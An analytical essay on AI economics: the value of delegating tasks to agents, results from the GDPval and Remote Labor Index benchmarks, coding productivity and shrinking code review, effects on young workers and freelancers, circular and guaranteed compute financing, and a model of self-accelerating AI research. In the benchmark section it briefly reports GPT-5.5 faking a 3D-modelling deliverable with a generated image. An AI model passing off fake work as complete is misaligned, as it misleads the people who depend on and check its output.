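Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would pay and what the buyer does pay. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues have estimated it for free online services by asking people how much money they would want to give one up for a month. The answers are rough, but revenue doesn't include this benefit at all. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, so more than a billion people use it without paying. OpenAI's advertising business had reached a run rate of $3 billion by early December, which is less than $3 a year per nonpaying user. Many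 of these users would presumably pay more than that to keep ChatGPT. Businesses also get a surplus when a model saves them more in wages than it costs.

AI companies can stay profitable despite competition. Sevilla and colleagues point out that markets with few sellers are often very profitable. They add that a company could also specialise, gain a lead through a secret technique or build models that learn about their users and become hard to replace. Anthropic's 85 percent margin shows that a seller can already charge several times what it costs to serve a customer. But Anthropic earned that margin when customers wanted more than its chips could supply, so it had little reason to cut prices. The company warns investors that margins may shrink if new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

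## When does AI replace or extend paid labour, and what is that worth?

An AI agent that does a $240 job for $10 usually saves its user less than $230, because someone has to check the result and a person has to do the job if the agent fails.

### What one delegated task is worth

Suppose a job takes a person h hours at an hourly wage of w, so it costs wh without AI. A buyer who delegates it pays c for compute and wr for r hours of checking. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the buyer also pays a person the full wh in the other 1 − p of cases. The expected gain is the difference between the two costs:

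wh − [c + wr + (1 − p)wh] = pwh − c − wr.

The table applies this to a four-hour task at $60 an hour.

| Success rate | Checking time | Wages saved | Compute | Checking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 hours | $192 | $10 | $30 | $152 |
| 30% | 1.5 hours | $72 | $10 | $90 | –$28 |

In the second case, halving the checking time would turn the buyer's loss into a gain of $17, while free compute would still leave a loss of $18. At this wage, ten minutes of checking cost as much as all the compute, so a model at a tenth of the price costs more overall if its work takes more than nine minutes longer to check. Doubling the spending on compute pays for itself if it raises the success rate by more than about four percentage points.

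The formula holds only if the checker catches every failure and failed work is worthless. It also covers only jobs the buyer would otherwise have paid a person to do. If the same job is worth just $100 to the buyer, they won't pay a person $240 to do it. But an agent with an 80 percent success rate and half an hour of checking yields 0.8 × $100 − $10 − $30 = $40. In that case AI increases the amount of work done without replacing anyone.

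### Two benchmarks of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied the same calculation to office work. The team at OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of them, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when *GDPval* launched in September 2025, won or tied 47.6 percent of the time.

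On average, a professional took 404 minutes ($361) to do one of these tasks, and an expert took 109 minutes ($86) to check a model's version. The last column below applies the formula to these averages.

| Model | Win rate | Times cheaper than a person, compute only | Times cheaper with checking and redoing | Gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | –$41 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | $19 |
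| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | $40 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | $54 |

GPT-4o had by far the lowest compute cost, about seven cents a task, but was the only model that lost its buyer money. Much better models have appeared since. Even if a model were free and always won, though, the buyer would still pay the $86 for checking, so costs could fall at most 4.2-fold unless people also checked less.

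The table counts only outright wins as successes, so a less demanding buyer would gain more. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29 percent of its work on those tasks as bad or catastrophic and the rest as acceptable or even better than the professional's. If the buyer accepts the rest, the success rate rises to about 82 percent and the gain to about $210. But the experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's work on those tasks as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong medical diagnoses. These catastrophic failures make up nearly 2 percent of all tasks. If the checker missed every one, an average loss of $3,000 each would cancel GPT-5's $54 gain.

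AI agents do much worse on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis, mostly from workers on the platform Upwork. The average project had taken a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633. Evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. The latest scores, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5.

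GPT-5 won 39 percent of its comparisons on GDPval but passed on only 1.7 percent of the Remote Labor Index projects, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. This gap has more to do with the kind of work than with the pass mark. The index counts ties as successes and the 39 percent doesn't, so the pass mark can't explain the lower score. GDPval tasks come with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of the context. The index uses whole projects, and in many of them an agent must operate design software and keep several files consistent. Among the failed projects it analysed, Scale Labs found amateurish quality in 46 percent, missing or unfinished parts in 36 percent, and corrupt or wrongly formatted files in 18 percent.

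Index projects also take people longer, but length alone does not seem to be the problem, since the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the longer ones. Models still cannot do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, yet they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer, so it is a poor measure for this kind of work.

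A buyer who gave every project in the index to Fable 5 would save about $100 in fees per project (15.8 percent of $633), if success doesn't depend on a project's price. The test allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of compute per project. If attempts cost more than $100 on average, the buyer would lose money even before paying anyone to check the work. A sensible buyer would send only the kinds of project that the model does well, which in the early tests included sound effects, logos and reports. Mazeika and colleagues measure cost savings by picking the cheaper successful option for each project after the results are known, which leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking.

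Using AI to check the work does not yet solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 percent. This means human evaluators rejected at least 64 percent of the projects the judge accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a room it was supposed to model in 3D, which a checker would notice only by opening the 3D file.

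### More code, less review

Benchmarks can't show what happens when a whole company adopts AI tools. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for colleagues to review) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

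Some of that increase would have happened anyway. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. They estimated a 1.46-fold gain at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose about 12 percent when a developer first used AI and kept rising as they used it more. Two stricter methods gave estimates of 14 to 18 percent for the average effect of adoption, but neither was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

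The extra pull requests look like real work. Their median size grew from 35 to 61 lines, and longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But bug fixes grew faster than new features, and He et al. couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or ones that AI had introduced.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI raised output 1.46-fold, it added about 14 pull requests per developer in April, at about $61 each. That is cheap compared with a developer's time, but the $61 doesn't include the cost of review.

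Each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the company coped mainly by checking less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review grew from 19 to 84 percent. In the formula, the company reduced r and hoped that p would not fall. So far p seems not to have fallen, because developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. But that measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. Checking is even less common in public GitHub repositories. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests there received no review.

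### Where the gains disappear

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the extra work into later stages of production. They matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated output of developers who use all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, relative to output without the tools.

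| Stage | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The gain shrinks at almost every stage that still needs people. Someone has to decide what to build, review the changes, combine them and prepare a release. Then users have to find the product and want it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the big app stores but no rise in total use of new apps during their first three months. Either the additional apps are poor or users haven't discovered them yet, and we can't tell which from the data.

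The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which means that they are poor substitutes. A simple version of their model, with equal weights on automated work X and human work H, is

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the exponent −3 follows from the 0.25 (1 − 1/0.25). If X and H both start at 1, doubling the automated work raises output by 21 percent. An unlimited amount of it raises output by only 26 percent, because the human work has not changed. Doubling both doubles output.

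Earlier studies of coding found smaller effects. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' output by only 3.6 percent. Their data end in 2024, before the current coding agents. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced programmers used AI most, but experienced ones got the productivity gains. This fits the idea that checking AI's code is the hard part.

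### Company results

The effects are even harder to find in company accounts. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2025*, 23 percent of respondents said their company was scaling up an AI agent system, and 39 percent reported that AI had any effect on company-wide operating profit. In Yotzov and colleagues' (2026) survey of executives, more than 80 percent of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over three years. Most of those three years came before the coding agents of 2026, and executives may not notice small changes.

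The task-level results would predict small changes for most firms. Suppose tasks that suit AI make up a tenth of a company's payroll and delegating them saves 30 percent of their cost. The total saving is 3 percent of payroll, and it appears in the accounts only if the company cuts paid hours or sells more. If employees spend the saved time on work that no customer pays for, profit stays the same or falls by the cost of the tools.

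### Young workers and freelancers

A company that needs fewer hours of routine work can stop hiring beginners. The Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, while overall employment continued to grow.

Remote work could also explain why companies hire fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI. These jobs are mostly done at a computer, so many of them can also be done from home. Companies that find beginners hard to train remotely, or that move such jobs abroad, will hire fewer young people even if AI does none of the work. To separate the two causes, researchers need to compare jobs that are equally suited to remote work but differ in their exposure to AI.

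Freelance platforms can partly separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, because their work was already remote before ChatGPT. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to early 2026. They found that demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7 percent after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers' ratings, education and job history became worse predictors of who got hired, and their hourly rate became a better one. Huxiu's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026) reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026. The whole market shrank by 19.1 percent, so AI's effect on beginners is probably smaller than the entry-level figure suggests. Still, problems with training people remotely can't easily explain why clients stopped buying small translation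 and writing jobs.

### Why doing more can earn less

When AI makes a kind of work abundant, the price of that work falls. If competition cuts the price of a job from $240 to $10, customers must order 24 times as many jobs to keep total spending the same. The two-input model shows what can happen when they don't. The table assumes that human work stays constant and that buyers pay for each input according to what its last unit adds to output.

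| Automated work | Total output | Share paid for automated work | Income from automated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 11% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.1% | 0.001 |

Twice as much automated work earns about a quarter of the original income. The rest goes to the people whose work has become the bottleneck. Huxiu describes an experienced marketing consultant who used AI to serve twice as many clients and raised their hourly rate by 20 percent.

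The equal weights are invented, and the 0.25 comes from software development, so the numbers are only illustrative. Lower prices can also create new demand, as with the $100 job that nobody would have hired a person to do. The number of generative-AI and creative-production contracts on Upwork rose 90 percent in the year to early 2026, while average pay per contract fell 13 percent. Total spending on them therefore grew by about 65 percent, but income from basic AI work fell 28 percent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies benefit from that finding. The two sets of figures are still compatible if clients pay less for routine AI work and more for complex projects.

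AI sellers can avoid the falling price by automating work that is still scarce. A model that reviewed code as reliably as an experienced engineer would relieve the bottleneck at the company He and colleagues describe, and its seller could charge a high price for it until competitors matched the model.

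## Who pays for compute before the revenue arrives?

AI companies order compute a year or more ahead, so they have to commit money they have not yet earned. Suppose a company's revenue triples each year, its chips arrive 18 months after it orders them, and it wants to spend half its revenue on compute. Revenue will be 5.2 times today's when the chips arrive, so the company has to commit now to a yearly compute bill of 2.6 times its present revenue. If revenue only doubles each year, that bill will be 92 percent of revenue when the chips arrive, instead of the planned half.

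In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Most of the money had to come from outside the company.

### Shares, credits and warrants

Equity is the simplest form of outside funding. An investor pays cash for shares and bears the loss if the company fails. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) describes how Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI after the success of ChatGPT, and how OpenAI became a key customer of Microsoft's cloud. Hyperscalers also sell shares, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion in equity in 2026, according to The Decoder.

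A cloud company can also pay for shares with cloud credits, which the recipient can spend only on that company's servers. Credits with a list price of $10 billion cost the cloud company far less than that if the servers would otherwise be idle, but close to $10 billion if it has to turn away paying customers. When an investment mixes cash and credits, the announced total may therefore be much higher than what the investor gave up.

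Chip makers can buy shares in their customers or let them pay later. Nvidia's customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter to July 2026, up from 45, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). By 25 October they owed Nvidia $81 billion, or about 64 days of sales, according to company filings cited in *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026).

A warrant gives its holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips, gave OpenAI warrants to buy AMD shares at a nominal price, according to Global Finance's *AI’s Financial Circle Game*. OpenAI could get up to 10 percent of AMD if it meets milestones. AMD pays no cash, but its other shareholders end up owning a smaller percentage of the company. For OpenAI, the warrants work as a rebate on AMD's chips, and the rebate grows if AMD's share price rises.

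### Loans and guarantees

Lenders to a company with no profits want something they can seize if it stops paying. In 2024 the neocloud CoreWeave borrowed $7.5 billion from a group led by the investment firm Blackstone, with chips and data centres as collateral, according to Quartz. A contract with a creditworthy customer can also reassure lenders. Meta agreed to buy any capacity under its deal with Nebius that Nebius could not sell to others. This let Nebius borrow on the strength of Meta's credit, one of its executives told The Information. Nvidia made CoreWeave a similar promise worth $6.3 billion, according to *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (Kahn, 2025).

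Under a residual value guarantee, the guarantor pays lenders the shortfall, up to a cap, if the borrower or tenant defaults and the collateral sells for less than the guaranteed amount. The guarantor provides no money at the start, so it can support far more lending than it could fund itself.

Epoch AI describes the clearest example, $34.5 billion of debt that finances Anthropic's use of more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Investors lend to a company set up for the deal, which buys the servers and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. Senior lenders provide $30 billion and are repaid first, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers their losses up to a reported $29 billion. Junior lenders provide the other $4.5 billion without a guarantee.

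If Anthropic stopped paying while all the debt was outstanding, the losses would depend on what the servers sold for:

| Sale price of the servers | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $0 | $0 | $2.5 billion |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

Most of the senior debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the junior debt pays 8.5 percent. Epoch AI treats the gap of 2.75 percentage points as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because senior lenders are also repaid first.

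Interest rates affect how much compute a dollar buys. The table below shows the yearly payment on $100 of chips if the buyer borrows the full price and repays it in five equal instalments. The CoreWeave rates, from December 2026, come from CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*.

| Loan | Interest rate | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's servers, senior and guaranteed | 5.75% | $23.60 |
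| CoreWeave's next loan, secured on Nvidia chips (expected) | about 7.25% | $24.60 |
| Anthropic's servers, junior | 8.5% | $25.40 |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds | 17.5% | $31.60 |

At the highest of these rates, a buyer pays 34 percent more for the same chips than at the lowest.

### Who gives what to whom

Announced totals in this industry often combine money a company has paid, money it will owe only if certain conditions are met, and money it hopes to spend. The table separates these amounts for some of the largest deals.

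| Deal | Supplier or investor gives | Other side gives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI, 2025 | Up to $100 billion for shares | Use of 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems | Letter of intent, no final agreement by the end of 2025 |
| Nvidia and SB Energy, 2026 | Guarantees of up to $105 billion | Nine buildings for OpenAI | Signed but conditional; Nvidia had paid nothing by 17 November |
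| Nvidia and SB Energy, 2026 | $1.5 billion | Shares in SB Energy | Paid in advance |
| AMD and OpenAI | Warrants for up to 10% of AMD | Purchase of up to 6 gigawatts of chips | Conditional on milestones |
| Oracle and OpenAI | Compute | Up to $300 billion over five years | Contract, starting in 2027 |
| Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic | About $15 billion for shares | About $30 billion of purchases | Investment reported as made, purchases promised |
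| Broadcom and Anthropic | Guarantee of up to $29 billion | Five-year lease of servers | Signed, pays only after a default |

In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. In November, Nvidia warned its shareholders that the two companies might never reach a final agreement.

In July 2026 Nvidia considered guaranteeing $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre in southern Ohio and separately financing $350 billion of chip purchases, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. Nvidia's market value fell by about $250 billion the next day, as Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia* recounts, and the company reworked the deal.

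The version Nvidia signed on 17 August caps the guarantees at $105 billion. They cover the value of the buildings rather than OpenAI's rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). Each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready for use, and Nvidia expects the first to do so in its fiscal year starting on 31 January 2028. After that, Nvidia would owe its main payment only if the tenant defaulted and failed to remedy the default. Perera also found a clause that lets a landlord sell a building and keep the right to Nvidia's payments, which could leave the new owner with a failed tenant and no guarantee.

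OpenAI's contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's revenue run rate of about $50 billion in November 2026. Oracle has to build the data centres before it can collect that money, and it has borrowed heavily to do so. Investors now want much higher interest to lend to Oracle. Over the three months to early December, the typical gap between its bond yields and those of safe benchmarks widened by 1.78 percentage points, compared with 0.15 for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to CNA.

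Anthropic depends on several suppliers that are also its investors. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, which rents computing from both and uses their chips. Microsoft and Nvidia's $15 billion investment covers about half of what Anthropic promised to spend on Microsoft's cloud and Nvidia's chips, so the rest must come from customers or other investors.

Google also supports some of the developers building data centres for Anthropic. Five projects have raised $15.2 billion of debt. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the data centres and supply the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google covers part of the lenders' losses. In return for its support at one site, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

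### A circular deal in numbers

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a supplier with a gross margin of 75 percent, close to Nvidia's, invests 10 in a customer that spends all 10 on the supplier's chips.

| Step | Change in supplier's cash | Revenue recorded | Shares held, at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier buys shares in the customer | –10 | 0 | 10 |
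| Customer buys chips | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| Supplier pays to have the chips made | –2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | –2.5 | 10 | 10 |

The supplier reports revenue of 10 and a gross profit of 7.5, although it has less cash than before. It also owns shares it bought for 10. The customer has chips but no cash, and nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything yet.

The value of the shares depends on whether end users will pay enough for what the customer does with the chips. If they don't and the customer fails, the supplier writes off the 10, which turns its earlier profit into a total loss of 2.5. If the shares keep their value, the supplier is 7.5 better off, and if they triple, it is 27.5 better off.

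The deal is a cheap bet only if the supplier had no other buyer for the chips. If someone else would have paid 10 in cash, the supplier could have made a profit of 7.5 without any risk. The investment then effectively costs it 10 and pays off only if the shares end up worth more than that. When chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, a supplier has little need to fund customers to sell its current stock. It may still do so to keep a promising customer from switching to a rival, or to secure later sales. The argument is weaker if the other buyers also depend on the supplier's money.

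Most real deals also bring in outside money. Kahn reports a NewStreet Research estimate that for every $10 billion Nvidia invested in OpenAI, Nvidia would receive $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments. At the same margin, Nvidia's cash would rise by $16.25 billion. The remaining $25 billion of those payments would have to come from OpenAI's customers, or from investors and lenders who expect those customers to pay later.

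### The comparison with telecoms around 2000

In the late 1990s, telecoms equipment makers such as Nortel, Lucent and Cisco lent customers money to buy their products. Just before the crash of 2001, Cisco's and Nortel's lending to customers exceeded 10 percent of annual revenue. The five largest makers' combined lending exceeded 123 percent of their earnings, according to Kahn. Customers had installed far more equipment than anyone needed. When many of these customers went bankrupt, the makers were left with bad loans as well as lost sales.

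Some telecoms companies went further and bought services from companies that agreed to buy equipment of equal value in return. These swaps raised reported revenue without adding real customers.

In late 2025 Nvidia told analysts that its deals with customers were tiny compared with its revenue, according to Quartz. That claim is harder to defend now. *Nvidia может поручиться за долги строителя дата-центра Anthropic на десятки миллиардов долларов* (2026) cites The Information's estimate that Nvidia's investments and credit support for neoclouds and large customers have reached about $170 billion. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. At that rate, the support equals about 37 percent of a year's revenue and 65 percent of a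 year's profit. The share of revenue is well above Cisco's and Nortel's, and the share of profit is about half that of the five telecoms makers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Nvidia, since guarantees may never cost it anything, whereas the telecoms makers had already lent the money.

Critics worry most about linked failures. If OpenAI's growth stalled, Nvidia could at once lose sales, the value of its shares in customers and some of the $81 billion that customers owe it. It would still have to honour $390 billion of supply commitments, mostly over the next few years. These commitments were $119 billion six months earlier, and the latest increase came mainly from long-term memory contracts. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial bubbles, told Global Finance that Nvidia would survive a disappointment but that its valuation might drop severely as its order book collapsed.

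Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, said in August that the company's risk was limited. She expected AI laboratories to provide about a quarter of its business the next year, and said its systems could serve other customers if a partner changed its plans (Fortune, 2026). This is a good answer if one laboratory fails, but it is less convincing if many customers cut their orders together.

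Defenders see the deals as a sensible way to organise a difficult construction project. Chips, buildings and electricity have to be ready at the same time, and a supplier that owns part of its customer has a reason to deliver on schedule. Bryan Routledge, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that chip and data-centre suppliers understand the technology better than most financiers do. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a strategist at the bank ING, told DW that the deals make strategic sense and that he sees no industry-wide risk from them.

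The best evidence for the defenders is that people are using the chips. Providers had rented out nearly every available AI chip in early 2026, whereas the telecoms companies installed equipment that stood idle. OpenAI and Anthropic took in about $27 billion from customers in the third quarter. But these figures don't show that customers will pay enough to fill data centres that open in 2028, and much of today's demand comes from laboratories that spend investors' money on research.

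Companies have issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, according to CNA. This weakens another argument for the defenders, which David Meier, an analyst at The Motley Fool, made in late 2025. He saw an important difference from the telecoms boom because much of the capital was equity, which spreads losses among many shareholders.

Another dispute is over how long chips keep their value as collateral. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University argued in October 2025 that AI chips last one to three years, although their owners spread the cost over five or six. If he were right, a five-year loan secured on chips would outlast its collateral. So far, the H100 renewals of early 2026 suggest that chips hold their value longer, but a glut could still make old chips nearly worthless.

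### Does finance limit compute?

Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 study of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Investors had provided nearly $50 billion of debt for a plan that Anthropic announced when its revenue was less than a fifth of that amount. Much of this financing was arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026, so it is a fair test of whether lenders will finance expected growth.

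The deals also protect lenders by releasing the money for the TPU servers in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt never far exceeds the collateral. For the data centres, lenders had to pay before construction was complete. The notes for TeraWulf's site pay 7.75 percent interest despite Google's support, and Epoch AI attributes that rate to risks such as construction delays.

Broadcom, Blackstone and the investment firm Apollo want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in this way by the end of 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, that would take up to about $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom guaranteed about 85 percent of it, as it did in the first deal, it could owe some $580 billion, and lenders would have to consider whether it could pay. The plan therefore depends on lenders accepting smaller guarantees as they gain experience. They may already be starting to, since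 Broadcom guaranteed a little under three-quarters of a $63 billion follow-up deal.

Hyperscalers have needed guarantees much less because their older businesses produce a lot of cash. In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests, was growing by 23 percent a year, while capital expenditure was growing by about 70 percent. If those trends continued, free cash flow, which is what remains after capital expenditure, would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026.

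The forecast was about right for the group. In the third quarter, the five companies spent $230 billion and generated $199 billion, a shortfall of $31 billion, compared with a surplus of $61 billion a year earlier, according to Binance Research figures in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the start of the shortfall to the second quarter.

Epoch AI had expected free cash flow to turn negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but it was already negative at both in the third quarter of 2026. Only Microsoft still paid for its investments from its own cash flow.

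These companies can be profitable even when their free cash flow is negative, because a company that spends $100 on servers pays the whole sum at once but deducts only about $20 a year from its profit if it expects them to last five years. Meta also had more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But its shares fell 7 percent after it reported its results, and its next data centres now depend more on what investors think of them.

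### The credit market in autumn 2026

The hyperscalers barely cut their spending plans when their cash ran short, which suggests that a lack of finance was not limiting them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, only slightly less than they had planned in July. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Hyperscalers also kept selling bonds, and the interest premium they pay rose by only 0.18 percentage points over three months.

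Weaker borrowers fared much worse. Over the same period, the premium rose by 1.18 percentage points on bonds for data-centre projects and by 5.57 points on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. CoreWeave said it planned to avoid further unsecured borrowing at such rates through 2027. It still expected to borrow more than 90 percent of the cost of its next project at 7 to 7.5 percent, with Nvidia chips as collateral.

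Under an Nvidia plan to help companies that buy its chips, six financial firms, including Apollo, Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, pledged in August to mobilise $500 billion. The pledge is not binding, and the firms had not provided any money by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times. Lenders want larger guarantees than Nvidia has offered. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, had said that Nvidia would cover at most 25 percent of a project's cost.

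Suppose lenders put up 100 for a project, the borrower fails, and the equipment sells for 60. The lenders lose 15 if a guarantee covers 25 percent of the loan, and nothing if it covers 40 percent or more. Lenders need a larger guarantee when the resale value of used chips is harder to predict.

Financing trouble at a neocloud can also delay a much stronger customer. Nscale, a British neocloud, has a $45 billion contract to supply Anthropic from a 460-megawatt site in West Virginia. Its listing documents say it has not yet secured the money to build or equip the first building, and Anthropic can leave the contract if the financing is not in place by a set deadline, according to The News International's *Nvidia in talks to back Nscale's $45bn Anthropic deal*. In early November Nvidia was discussing a guarantee for the project but had signed nothing.

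Epoch AI's conclusion therefore holds for the strongest buyers and for projects that they or their suppliers will guarantee, but not for every company that builds for them. UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* reports that Bank of America forecasts $685 billion of new AI-related debt in 2027, 31 percent more than in 2026, followed by a fall to $531 billion in 2028. If the forecast is right, companies that want to keep increasing their spending in 2028 will have to pay for more of it from revenue or by selling shares.

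## Is there a closed loop, and is it strong enough to accelerate by itself?

A closed loop exists because AI companies use their own models in research and spend sales revenue on compute. Nobody knows whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself. There are two recent estimates of the strength of its research part. One is below the level needed for acceleration and the other is almost exactly at that level, but both have wide margins of error.

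### Three different claims

The weakest claim is that a loop exists, meaning that some of what AI produces goes back into making AI. Many technologies have such a loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the tools that engineers use to design better chips.

A stronger claim is that the loop would keep capability growing at a steady percentage rate even if nobody added researchers or outside money. The strongest claim is that the percentage rate would itself rise under those conditions, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case in which capability becomes infinite in finite time.

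Years of fast progress don't establish either of the stronger claims, because outside inputs were growing too. Total staff at frontier laboratories grew by a factor of two to three a year from 2023 to 2025, and investors paid for much of the compute.

Automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee acceleration, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, automated researchers can slow down just as human ones do. The mathematician I. J. Good thought otherwise, writing in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

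### Why the threshold is one

Suppose that the speed at which some quantity A grows depends only on its own level:

speed of growth ∝ A^x.

The exponent x is the strength of the loop. When A doubles, growth becomes 2^x times as fast, but the next doubling has twice as far to go. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − x) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, later ones take:

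| Strength of the loop (x) | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loop) | 24 months | 192 months |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10 months | 7 months |

At an exponent of 0.5, the loop helps a great deal, but growth still slows. At 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. No real quantity can grow that way, so the exponent must eventually fall.

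A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities of its steps. When several loops feed the same quantity, their strengths add up.

### The full condition

Cunningham and colleagues put the research loop and the money loops into one condition. AI progress accelerates by itself if

ab/(1 − φ) + y(t + d) + by(e + k)/(1 − φ) > 1.

Each letter is an elasticity:

- a: the speed of algorithmic improvement with respect to capability
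- b: capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency
- φ: the speed of algorithmic improvement with respect to the algorithmic efficiency already reached
- y: output with respect to capability
- t and d: capability with respect to training compute and to data
- e and k: the speed of algorithmic improvement with respect to experimental compute and to inference compute

The expression ab/(1 − φ) gives the strength of the loop in which AI finds better algorithms and those algorithms make better AI. Dividing by 1 − φ accounts for the effect of past discoveries on later ones. If φ is −1, because earlier researchers already found the easy ideas, the loop is half as strong as it would be if φ were 0.

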